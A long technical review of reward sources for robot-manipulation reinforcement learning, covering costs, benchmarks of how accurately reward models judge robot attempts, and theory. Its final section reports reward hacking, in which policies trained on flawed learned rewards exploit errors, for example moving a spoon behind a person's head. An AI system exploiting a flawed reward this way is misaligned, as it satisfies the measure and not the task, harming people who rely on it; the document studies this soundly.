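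Contact between objects is hard to simulate, and Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, writes that RL has yet to deliver strong results in manipulation for this reason. The results from HIL-SERL and RECAP contradict that claim about RL in general, but not about RL in simulation, because both systems practised on real robots. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, writes that the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy without changes, but that this method works less well for many other tasks. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof that is correct during training is also correct afterwards.

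### Practising on the job

*VLA-Precision* concludes that robots should practise in the real world because simulation differs from reality. Sergey Levine, in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, also argues that they should keep improving from experience while they work. A robot that practises in the real world doesn't need a model of how cloth folds or a plug catches on its socket, because it handles actual cloth and plugs.

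Real-world RL currently has the better evidence for difficult manipulation. But HIL-SERL, RECAP, RL Token and RoboReward share an author, Levine, so results from unconnected groups would strengthen the case. In RECAP and RL Token, people still judged the attempts. If every robot is to learn while it works, a learned reward will probably have to replace those human judgements. Lee and colleagues' experiment gives an early estimate of the resulting drop in performance. Success fell from 75% to 50% on one task and from 90% to 80% on the other.

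The two approaches can also be combined. A policy could learn most of a task in simulation from a reward formula, then practise the last few millimetres of movement on a real robot using a learned reward model.

### A fair comparison

No published study appears to compare hand-written rewards, demonstrations and foundation-model feedback on equal budgets. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes a partial comparison, between an imitation policy and RL policies based on human scores, the policy's own image features or an existing visual reward. Every RL policy would start from the same point and get the same amount of robot practice. The plan doesn't include a hand-written reward.

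A study that settled the question would need about seven groups:

| Group | Source of feedback |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | Extra demonstrations and corrections, with no reward |
| Hand-written reward | An engineer's formula, with any sensors the engineer can fit |
| Generated code | A language model's formula, using the same measurements |
| Reward from demonstrations | A classifier or an inferred reward |
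| General VLM | A current model with an instruction and camera images |
| Trained reward model | Robometer or a successor, without extra training on the task |
| Human scores | A person who judges every attempt |

All the groups would start from the same policy and get the same robot time. All but the last, which serves as a reference, would also get the same number of hours of human work per task. The engineer could use those hours to tune a formula, while the demonstration groups used them to record demonstrations. Since RECAP's results depended heavily on the algorithm, the study should use at least two algorithms and give every group the same opportunity to tune its settings.

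Success should be easy to measure on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, and harder to measure on others, such as folding a towel. People who don't know which group trained a policy should judge the final attempts by rules fixed in advance. They should also record speed and damage, because a policy can open a drawer but break its handle.

Twenty trials wouldn't be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 75%, each group needs about 55 trials per task. To detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, it needs about 200. Five training runs per group on each task, with 40 trials of each trained policy, would provide those 200. Across four tasks and all the groups, that makes 5,600 trials for each algorithm, which would take about 93 hours at a minute each. The six RL groups would also need 120 training runs, which would take 90 hours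 at 45 minutes each.

The two groups with formulas should also be allowed to train in simulation, where formulas have done best, and the time spent building the simulator should count towards their budget. The visual judges could then score images from the same simulator, so that the comparison doesn't credit a formula with the benefits of simulated practice. If the formula worked better than the other rewards on the drawer but worse on the towel, the choice of reward would depend on how easily people can measure the task. If all the RL groups finished within a few percentage points of each other, cost and reliability would matter more than performance.

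## What each source of reward costs

Supporters of foundation-model feedback argue that it makes rewards easier to specify, because a user can type a sentence instead of tuning a formula or recording demonstrations. Critics reply that it only replaces that effort with simulation, computation on graphics cards, or the work of people who recorded the videos used to train a reward model. Both can be right, because the people who pay for the data often aren't the ones who use the model.

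Each source needs different things when a team adds one more task:

| Source | People's time | Robot time | Sensors or simulator | Computing | Delay per judgement | To change the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (imitation) | Steering the robot | The same hours | Remote controls, cameras | Fine-tuning the policy | None | Record again |
| Hand-written reward | Tuning the formula | Little, if training is simulated | Simulator, or sensors on the robot | A training run per version | Negligible | Adapt the formula and retune |
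| Generated reward code | Writing a fitness function | Little, if training is simulated | Simulator | Dozens of training runs | Negligible | New fitness function, new search |
| General VLM | Writing an instruction, checking scores | Hours of practice | Camera | A fee per query | Seconds to minutes | New instruction, new practice |
| Trained reward model | Writing an instruction, checking scores | Hours of practice | Camera | One graphics card | Seconds | New instruction, new practice |

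### The price of a demonstration

In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), an operator recorded 150 demonstrations in two hours, or about 48 seconds each, including resetting the scene. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) used two people, who together produced one demonstration every 47 seconds, or 38 per person-hour. Each person-hour yielded only about 14 minutes of footage. Harder set-ups are slower, and *Duet* (2026) reports an average of 228 seconds per successful recording for tasks that need two robots.

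Fine-tuning a general-purpose policy on a new task takes roughly 50 to 100 demonstrations. *Virtual Try-On* used 50 per task, and *DREAM* (2026) collected 100. SmolVLA, a small policy, succeeded 73.3% of the time after fine-tuning on those 100. At the speeds above, 100 demonstrations take 1.3 to 6.3 hours.

Estimates of the price vary much more than estimates of the speed. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) used an AI model to estimate that the labour for one usable hour of data in North America costs about $290, with a range of $190 to $520. It also reports a quote from China of about $117 per hour for the full service. If a person-hour yields 14 minutes of footage, $290 per usable hour works out at about $68 per person-hour. *SUN* (2026) assumes only $7.25 per person-hour. At that wage, its automated way of collecting demonstrations becomes cheaper than a person after 16 to 57 demonstrations, depending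 on the task. At ten times that wage, it would become cheaper after at most about a tenth as many demonstrations.

Foundation-model rewards have to compete with demonstrations, which are also getting faster and cheaper to produce. One person can film people doing a task by hand at 214 episodes an hour, and *Virtual Try-On* converts such videos into robot demonstrations. *PyRUA-DataFarm* uses an AI agent to produce demonstrations in simulation, at an average of $107 for the first hour of data on a task and $81 for each further hour. *DREAM* needs 36 minutes of preparation for one task and 95 for another, then a few seconds per demonstration. Its total time falls below a human operator's after 73 demonstrations on the first task and 168 on the second.

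Large shared datasets cost far more than the demonstrations for one task. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people at 13 institutions spent 12 months recording 76,000 successful demonstrations with 18 robots. They also kept about 16,000 failed attempts. The successful recordings last 350 hours in total, or seven hours per person. Much of the work went into making the recordings varied. For each of 564 scenes, somebody had to move the robot, position and calibrate the cameras, and list the possible tasks. Crowdworkers then wrote up to three instructions for each recording. At $290 per usable hour, the labour for 350 hours would cost about $101,500, which is probably an underestimate because the robots were moved so often.

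### The price of a formula

A hand-written reward mainly requires the engineer's time, and how much depends on the number of versions needed. In a survey of practitioners by Booth and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal. The time spent on a first version is therefore a poor estimate of the total.

Computing adds little to the cost of a hand-written reward function. The racing drone Swift trained in 50 minutes on one workstation, so an engineer could test ten versions of its reward in a little over eight hours. Measuring the reward function's inputs can cost more, since it may require building a realistic simulator or installing motion-capture cameras, as with the 42 used for Swift's successor.

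Generated reward code replaces much of the engineer's tuning with computing. One Eureka search needs up to 80 training runs, and the full method of five searches needs up to 400. Each search took Ma and colleagues less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards, so one search uses at most 192 card-hours and five use at most 960. At an assumed $2 per card-hour, one search costs at most $384 and all five at most $1,920. If an engineer is paid $70 an hour, saving about 5.5 hours of tuning would cover one search, and saving about 27 hours would cover all five. Newer hardware and faster simulators have probably reduced these costs since 2023.

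*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) avoids the training runs altogether. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, writes the program that controls a simulated arm. After an attempt, it receives a log and a few images, works out what went wrong and rewrites the program. In one task the arm never moved towards a drinks can, because the program was searching for a silver object and the can appeared red in the image. The agent fixed this, then a second error in which a red marker on the bin skewed the can's estimated position.

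| Task | Model calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 3 | 100% |
| Put a can in a bin | 2 | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 20 | 91% |

In the remaining stacking failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. The agent identified the cause but didn't find a solution.

Kumar describes the method as much cheaper than Eureka but with lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale RL. This is a judgement, since the two systems weren't tested on the same tasks. The number of calls also understates the effort, because the success rates of the intermediate stacking programs must have come from repeated attempts. The choice of agent matters too, as OpenAI's Codex solved none of the three tasks within the same number of rewrites. Nobody has to design a reward for this method, but the log includes the simulator's own reward.

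### The price of a judgement

Wang and colleagues allowed RL-VLM-F up to 20,000 comparisons for each of their three robot-arm tasks. Each comparison takes two calls to the vision-language model, so one task could take up to 40,000 calls. That many calls would cost $40 at an assumed tenth of a cent each, or $400 at one cent each. Access could be a tighter limit than price. For folding a cloth, the researchers allowed only 500 comparisons because of OpenAI's quota for GPT-4V.

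In RL-VLM-F, a small reward model scores each step, so the VLM makes only one comparison per 100 steps. At that rate, 20,000 comparisons cover 2 million steps, which would take a real robot about 56 hours at ten steps per second. If somebody had to supervise the robot, their time would cost far more than the queries. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tries to get more information from each query by having the VLM rank several images at once.

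Scoring an attempt only at the end requires even less feedback. In Lee and colleagues' real-robot experiment, 6,000 steps of practice required as few as 86 scores per task.

Delay becomes a problem when a model has to reason about every frame. Schroeder and colleagues timed three models on two videos of 20 frames each. They ran their own 8-billion-parameter model, SOLE-R1, on one H100 graphics card and used the other two over the internet.

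| Model | Average time per frame | 20-frame attempt | 86 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 1 s | 20 s | 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.05 s | 2.7 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 9.15 s | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The last two columns extrapolate from the measured averages. The models must score the frames of one video one at a time, because each score depends on the previous one, but they can score several videos at once. The speed of the online models also varied from day to day. Even so, a robot that had to wait three minutes for each score would be idle most of the time.

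Automatic scoring saves money only if it frees somebody's time. If a person has to put the toy monkey back after every attempt, that person can also press a key to record whether the attempt succeeded. Automatic scoring is valuable when the robot can reset the scene itself, or when one person looks after many robots.

### Costs that users don't see

Other laboratories had already paid for the videos behind RoboReward, including more than 7,000 RoboArena attempts that people had scored.

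Lee and colleagues still had to turn successes into examples of failure, which took at least seven model calls for each demonstration they relabelled. They ran this process, which they call "offline, high-cost", in advance because it was too slow and complicated to use inside RL at scale.

The final training was comparatively small, at about 4,200 updates, but a person also had to review the test set. At an assumed 30 seconds each, the 2,831 examples that passed would take about 24 hours to review, and the reviewer also had to watch the ones that failed.

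Users may have to check some of the feedback themselves. *Preference VLM* (2025) sorts a VLM's comparisons into those that are probably right and those that are doubtful, then sends some of the doubtful ones to people. The user sets in advance how many to send. People's answers also help to train the VLM, so each check can improve its later judgements. Users who only want to select or filter whole attempts can check less, since the survey by Liang and colleagues finds that the best models' final scores are good enough for that.

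### How many tasks it takes to break even

Suppose a team has a robot arm and a general-purpose policy that occasionally succeeds at new tasks. It wants to add N tasks that people can demonstrate by steering the arm. The robot can reset each scene itself, for example by pushing a drawer shut. For each source of reward,

total cost = fixed cost + N × cost per task

The example uses the North American estimate above of $70 an hour for labour and assumes that a graphics card costs $2 an hour. It leaves out the price of the robot and assumes that every source of reward leads to an equally good policy. Assuming equally good policies favours the automatic judges, since the person's scores led to the best policies in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

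| Source | Fixed cost | Cost per task | Inputs from experiments | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | $500 | $200 | 100 demonstrations, 38 per person-hour | $500 for controls and set-up; 8 card-hours per task |
| Hand-written reward | $7,000 | $720 | None | 100 hours to build a simulator; 10 hours and 10 card-hours per task |
| Generated reward code | $7,000 | $594 | At most 192 card-hours per search | 100 hours to build a simulator; 3 hours per task |
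| Person scoring attempts | $1,400 | $72 | None | 20 hours to set up RL; 1 hour and 1 card-hour per task |
| General VLM | $1,750 | $24 | 86 attempts per task | 25 hours of set-up; 15 minutes of checking and 1 card-hour per task; 5 cents per attempt |
| Downloaded reward model | $2,450 | $10 | None | 35 hours of set-up; 5 minutes of checking and 2 card-hours per task |

Setting up the two automatic judges includes testing them on recorded attempts before any training. The downloaded model takes the longest to set up because the team also has to install it and fine-tune it on local data.

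With these numbers, demonstrations are cheapest for up to 7 tasks, when they cost $1,900 and the general VLM costs $1,918. The VLM is cheapest from 8 to 49 tasks. At 50 it costs the same as the downloaded reward model, which is cheapest beyond that. For 100 tasks, demonstrations cost $20,500, the VLM $4,150 and the downloaded model $3,450. The last two differ by only ten hours of labour, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

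Formulas have higher fixed costs and higher costs per task than demonstrations, so they are never the cheapest option here. The result would be different for a walking robot, because nobody can steer its legs to record demonstrations.

Many of the inputs are guesses, and changing just one can change the answer:

| Change | Cheapest source, by number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Demonstrations 1–7, general VLM 8–50, downloaded model from 51 |
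| 50 demonstrations are enough | Demonstrations 1–14, general VLM 15–50, downloaded model from 51 |
| Each demonstration takes one operator 228 seconds | Demonstrations 1–2, person scoring 3–7, general VLM 8–50, downloaded model from 51 |
| Somebody has to reset the scene during the hour of practice | Demonstrations 1–7, person scoring from 8 |
| The simulator and scenes already exist, and adapting a formula takes one hour | Hand-written reward 1–26, general VLM 27–50, downloaded model from 51 |
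| The team also pays $101,500 for the reward model's training data | Demonstrations 1–7, general VLM 8–7,300, reward model from 7,301 |

The choice between a person and a model depends most on resets. If somebody has to be there anyway to reset the robot, neither automatic judge ever becomes cheaper than having that person judge. A ready-made simulator helps hand-written rewards just as much, because it removes their largest cost.

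The last row supports the critics, since no ordinary team would train a reward model from scratch to save $14 per task compared with using a general VLM. But if 1,000 teams download the same model, the $101,500 cost works out to about $100 per team, half the cost of demonstrating a single task.

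## How accurately reward models judge robot behaviour

The break-even calculation assumed that every source of reward leads to an equally good policy, but reward models differ in how accurately they judge attempts. A fair first test of a reward model uses attempts by policies that were not trained on its rewards, because those policies cannot have learned to exploit its errors.

### A benchmark of real failures

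The survey by Liang and colleagues, a different team from Robometer's, includes such a test, RRM-Bench-1K. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, filmed by up to three cameras, and none of the failures were staged. Annotators marked every completion, failed try and reversal, and a program turned the marks into a reference progress score for each moment.

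Four test sets separate real success from things that usually accompany it.

| Test set | Example | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes a watering motion, but the plant gets no water | Score it below an attempt that waters the plant |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right basket |
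| Success later undone | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Decisive view hidden | The robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, out of the wrist camera's view | Report that the video doesn't show enough |

Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges. Nineteen were specialised evaluators, including versions of Robometer, RoboReward, SOLE-R1, GVL and TOPReward. Seven were general VLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the last was Jev 1.14, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

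### Ranking finished attempts

In 28 of the tasks, some attempts got further than others. Liang and colleagues checked how often the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. This was true in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and in 75% for both Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a reward model with 27 billion parameters. TOPReward's rate was 38%, below the 44% expected from a random choice. The gap between 85% and 75% is about three tasks, so the order of the leaders is uncertain, but all three clearly beat chance.

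Final scores also worked well for filtering recordings. The table shows the results when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring tenth of all attempts. The last column gives the share of failed attempts that scored at least as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task, based on 34 failures from the first two test sets.

| Judge | Fully completed attempts among those kept | Failures scored like successes |
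|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% |
| VLAC-8B, an older specialised model | 40% | 72% |
| Random choice | 47% | – |

Choosing the best attempts is easier than deciding whether an attempt succeeded, because it doesn't require a cutoff score for success. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested judges on the second task, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

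The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It is older than the strongest models in RRM-Bench-1K, so current ones may do better. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. None exceeded 0.60 on precise assembly, where whether a peg is fully inserted may affect only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video to the important area raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't correct this.

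*FailBench* also found that five specialised detectors did worse than the VLMs they were built from. RoboReward 8B scored only 0.62, although its smaller version did well in RRM-Bench-1K's filtering test, where 93% of the attempts it selected were complete. These results are compatible because a filter that keeps only the top tenth of attempts isn't affected by most of the judge's mistakes about the rest.

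### Scoring every step

A reward model that scores a robot throughout an attempt also has to detect setbacks, such as a dropped object. Liang and colleagues compared each model's scores at moments one second apart, wherever the reference score had changed between them. Of these 17,381 changes, 1,702 (9.8%) were setbacks.

The F1 score measures how well each judge detected setbacks. It combines precision, the share of reported setbacks that were real, with recall, the share of real setbacks that the judge reported.

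F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect judge, and it is low if either quantity is low. These are results from a single camera:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given two images at a time | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
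| Robometer | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Calling every change a setback | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.178 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 from a single camera, 0.366. It caught about 415 of the 1,702 setbacks and reported about 150 that hadn't happened. Robometer was only slightly better than a rule that calls every change a setback, and RoboReward was worse.

Reward models that did well at one task did not necessarily do well at the other. RoboReward selected finished attempts well, but its five grades are so coarse that its score stayed the same across 73% of the changes. VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting setbacks, but it scored half of the 34 failures like successes.

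Missed setbacks matter because they can lead to a robot being rewarded for undoing its progress. Suppose a robot earns 1 point whenever the judge labels a step as progress and loses 1 point whenever it labels one as a setback. Given two images at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 92% of real progress, so a step forward would earn 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 points on average. It recognised 35.5% of setbacks and labelled the rest as progress, so a setback would earn an average of 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points instead of losing 1. If these rates held for drawers, a robot could earn points both by opening one and by pushing it shut again.

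How often the general VLMs reported a setback also depended on its type. They detected drops and failed releases much more often than setbacks overall, but after a robot put something in the wrong place, they were hardly more likely to report a setback than at any other time. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success unless the judge checks it against the instruction.

The benchmark may somewhat understate the judges' accuracy. About half of the setbacks come at the end of a failed attempt, when the reference score loses the gains it made during the attempt. If a judge's score never rose during the attempt, it has no gains to lose, but the benchmark still counts a miss. A judge can also score lower for reacting a second late.

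Only 66 of the setbacks undid something the robot had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these and RoboReward detected none. But all 66 came from seven attempts, so they are weak evidence of how either model would perform elsewhere.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Developers often test reward models with value-order correlation (VOC), the measure used for GVL and TOPReward. Liang and colleagues showed its weakness with a "judge" that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any real judge's, even though it gave every attempt the same final score and never indicated a setback.

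Progress rises with time in a successful attempt, but it can fall when something goes wrong. If a robot opens a drawer over five frames and then pushes it shut over the next five, the correct progress scores are 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0%. Their correlation with time is −0.29, while a judge that only tracked elapsed time would get 1. Because VOC would penalise the correct judge here, researchers normally calculate it only on successful attempts, which can't show whether a judge notices failure.

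Like the clock, real judges can reward elapsed time rather than progress. RoboReward's VOC was 0.807, among the highest of the specialised models, although it was the worst of them at detecting setbacks. Liang and colleagues also examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. Robometer's scores followed elapsed time more closely than progress in 75% of them, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

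A reward model with a high VOC on one set of recordings may score lower on another. TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B had an average VOC of 0.87 in its developers' tests and 0.379 in RRM-Bench-1K. The drop is large, but it isn't an exact measure because the two tests used different videos and calculated the correlation differently.

### When the camera misses the important part

Hiding the decisive evidence made 24 of 26 judges less accurate at telling progress from setbacks. In the bottle-opener example, where the robot succeeded, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. The low score would be reasonable if it meant "no evidence of success", but a training algorithm would treat it as a failure.

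None of the 27 judges, as tested, could report that it lacked evidence. Some videos showed nothing relevant to the task. When Liang and colleagues gave the general VLMs pairs of images from these videos, six of the seven still reported progress on 55–99% of the changes.

This is partly due to the prompt, which required the models to answer either +1 or −1 even if the images were ambiguous. When the same models scored the whole video, their scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible when nothing relevant is visible. The result therefore shows that these set-ups give the models no way to express doubt, but a general VLM might still recognise a useless view if the prompt allowed that answer.

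Adding camera angles can make a reward model more accurate. On 205 clips filmed from three angles, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score on setbacks rose from 0.348 with the main camera to 0.514 with all three when it compared two moments at a time. Some of the errors in single-camera tests therefore come from the camera position.

### Agreement with people

A robot can complete a task and still do it badly. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested whether reward models detect this. It used real attempts from RoboArena and three reward models: ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM trained to score robot progress. For each pair of attempts at the same task, it checked whether the model ranked higher the attempt that human evaluators had scored higher.

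On picking up and placing objects, the judges agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. Agreement was only 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three reward models gave it high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, yet the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

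Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues ranked the attempts. They added up the scores from every step, so an attempt that makes early progress can rank above one that finishes the task. Suppose each attempt has ten frames. An attempt that progresses evenly from 10% to 100% totals 5.5, while one that starts at 10%, moves to 20% and then stays at 80% for the other eight frames totals 6.7. Even a model that scored every frame correctly would rank the unfinished attempt higher. Adding up the scores is still a fair way to test a reward given at every step, but it may underestimate how well the models judge the final result.

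Tian and colleagues argue that reward models are too generous because they have seen too few real failures. To test this, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions alone made little difference. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use.

Adding step-by-step scores for the failed attempts improved results by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring. Nobody had scored each step of those attempts by hand, so the researchers asked GVL for scores ten times and kept a set that agreed with the human preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains show that failed attempts at a task can help a judge with that task, but not that it will do better on new ones.

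Another explanation is that cameras miss things people can feel or hear. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without feeling the forces involved. This is convincing for a spilled nut, which anyone can see, but less so for a peg that isn't quite inserted, since the *FailBench* models scored close to chance on assembly. Better training data and better sensors probably fix different mistakes.

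### The same task in different words

A reward model should give a robot's attempt the same score whether the instruction is "open the middle drawer" or "make sure the middle drawer is open". *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 real-robot attempts and 21,673 reworded instructions, or about nine per attempt. The rewordings changed individual words, sentence structure, or whether the instruction described an action or a goal.

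Rewording often changed the scores that general VLMs gave considerably, and could change a verdict from failure to success for the same video. The effect grew as the wording moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning didn't reliably prevent it. Reward models trained on robot attempts were much more stable, an advantage of specialised training that the *FailBench* results don't capture.

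This sensitivity to wording weakens one of the main attractions of a VLM judge, which is that the user only has to type a sentence. Two users who want the same behaviour but describe it differently could train their robots on different rewards. A user could average the scores over several wordings, but each extra wording adds another query, and averaging wouldn't help if the scores were wrong for all of them.

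### Formulas and people make mistakes too

VLM-based judges look less bad when compared with hand-written success checks, which can leave out part of the task or measure the wrong thing. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the checks for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and found 61 errors affecting 49 of the tasks. Forty errors counted failures as successes, and 21 did the reverse.

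In one task, a robot had to press a bell, but the success check accepted a gripper that stopped above it. After the researchers corrected the check, one policy's success rate on the task fell from 95% to 20%. Another check rejected a stapler that was on its mat as instructed, because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. Several checks read the command sent to the gripper instead of its actual position, so they treated an object as released while the robot was still holding it.

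When Song and colleagues re-scored whole sets of attempts with the corrected checks, the result changed for at most 9.1% of any policy's attempts. This suggests that a formula using exact simulator data is usually more accurate than a VLM judging from video. However, the 9.1% figure can't be compared directly with a VLM's error rate, because the attempts were different and the audit may have missed some errors.

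Averages can hide much larger errors in particular tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an analysis of 413 failures by one strong agent. In 98 of them (24%), the success check either contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned. On part of another benchmark, corrections from an audit raised one method's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%.

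On a real robot, a formula also depends on sensors. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies simulated attempts in which a check based on the robot's own joint readings reports success even though the object is in the wrong place. It is hard to say how common such errors are in general, because researchers report the error rates of success checks far less often than the success rates those checks produce (Wan, Yue and colleagues, *No Free Checker*, 2026).

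Human labels aren't perfect either. Wan and colleagues consider them the closest available measure of what the task is meant to achieve, but warn that they can be subjective or inconsistent. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the *FailBench* attempts and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. The attempts they didn't inspect probably include some with the same problems. Two people agreed on every error that Song and colleagues reported, but in those cases the images clearly contradicted the check.

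The comparison with human rankings would be more informative if several people had scored each attempt independently. If two people disagreed on 10% of pairs, a judge that agreed with one of them 90% of the time would match another person. Agreement of 52–62% on tool use would still be poor unless people disagreed with each other almost as often as the judge disagreed with them.

### What a judge of every step would have to show

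Before using a judge for step-by-step reward, a developer should compare it with simple rules on attempts that go wrong. In RRM-Bench-1K, a rule that labels every change as progress gets an F1 of 0.95 on progress and 0 on setbacks, for an average of 0.47. Nine of the 18 specialised judges tested with one camera had a lower average.

The judge must also raise very few false alarms, because progress is much more common than setbacks. Out of 1,000 changes in RRM-Bench-1K, about 98 are setbacks and 902 are progress. A judge that caught 90% of the setbacks but mistook 10% of the progress for setbacks would report about 88 real setbacks and 90 false ones. If it mistook 1% of the progress for setbacks, it would report about nine false ones.

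Evaluations should report results separately for each kind of setback, because good results on dropped objects could hide poor results on wrong destinations. They should also include many more than seven attempts in which the robot loses something it had achieved. The reward model should give nearly the same score when someone rewords the instruction or moves the camera to another clear view, and it should have an output for uncertain cases.

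The test attempts should come from robots and laboratories that weren't in the training data, and at least two people should score them independently. A reward model that passed this test would still need to be tried in actual training.

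## What happens when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward

Developers would like to judge rewards by testing them only on recorded attempts, because that takes far less work than training a policy with every candidate. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policies trained with it. But Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward with a low error can still produce a policy with high regret, meaning a large gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one.

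### How a small error becomes a large loss

A reward model's error is an average over a fixed set of attempts, but training changes which attempts the robot makes. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attempts at the drawer task. In one, the robot drags the cabinet forward, and the reward model gives this a reward of 1 instead of 0. It scores the other 999 correctly, so its average error is 0.001. If dragging the cabinet is easier than opening the drawer, a policy trained on this reward may drag it every time. The best policy would earn a true reward of 1 per attempt and this one would earn 0, so the regret would be 1.

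*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret that depends on the reward's error on the data used to check it and on a coverage factor. The coverage factor is large when the trained policy often does things that the data rarely contains, and it has no upper limit. In the drawer example, dragging goes from one attempt in 1,000 to every attempt. That 1,000-fold increase turns an average error of 0.001 into a regret of 1.

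This also happens in practice. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on more than 52,000 comparisons each. They then trained one group of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, true reward | Success, learned reward |
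|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which kept falling after the spoon had passed the mouth. It therefore gave its highest scores to a robot that moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards scored these policies above the ones trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned rewards, not the training algorithm. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy also produced poor policies.

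### Why accuracy can still predict success

The conditions in Lee and colleagues' experiment were much more favorable. Their policies had already learned the three simulated tasks from demonstrations, and the training algorithm, DSRL, only selects among movements the policy can already produce, so the attempts during training probably looked much like the held-out ones. The reward models were also closely related, consisting of one original model and versions of it saved at different stages of further training. Such versions probably make similar mistakes at different rates, while two unrelated models with the same accuracy may make different mistakes. Even under these conditions, a correlation of 0.83 means that accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in success (0.83² = 0.69).

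Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out when a wrong reward does little harm. One case is when the wrong score is still below the initial policy's average, because training generally makes below-average behaviour rarer. Another is when the initial policy almost never does the behaviour being scored, but how rare it must be for the proof to apply depends on training time, and the limit shrinks exponentially as training continues. A robot that initially drags the cabinet once in 1,000 attempts may therefore never learn to rely on dragging in a short run, but may do so in a long one. The proofs concern simplified language models, so they explain the robot results only by analogy.

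Some reward errors even help a policy learn. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre behaviour that it already produces often, and that scoring that behaviour too low can help the policy move beyond it. They also found that partial credit can slow learning when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones at the start of training. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' policies improved faster with learned progress scores than with learned success labels, so whether partial credit helps seems to depend on the starting policy.

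Research on language models has compared many more reward models, with mixed results on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relationship, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but training also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading when the benchmark's examples differ from what the policy produces.

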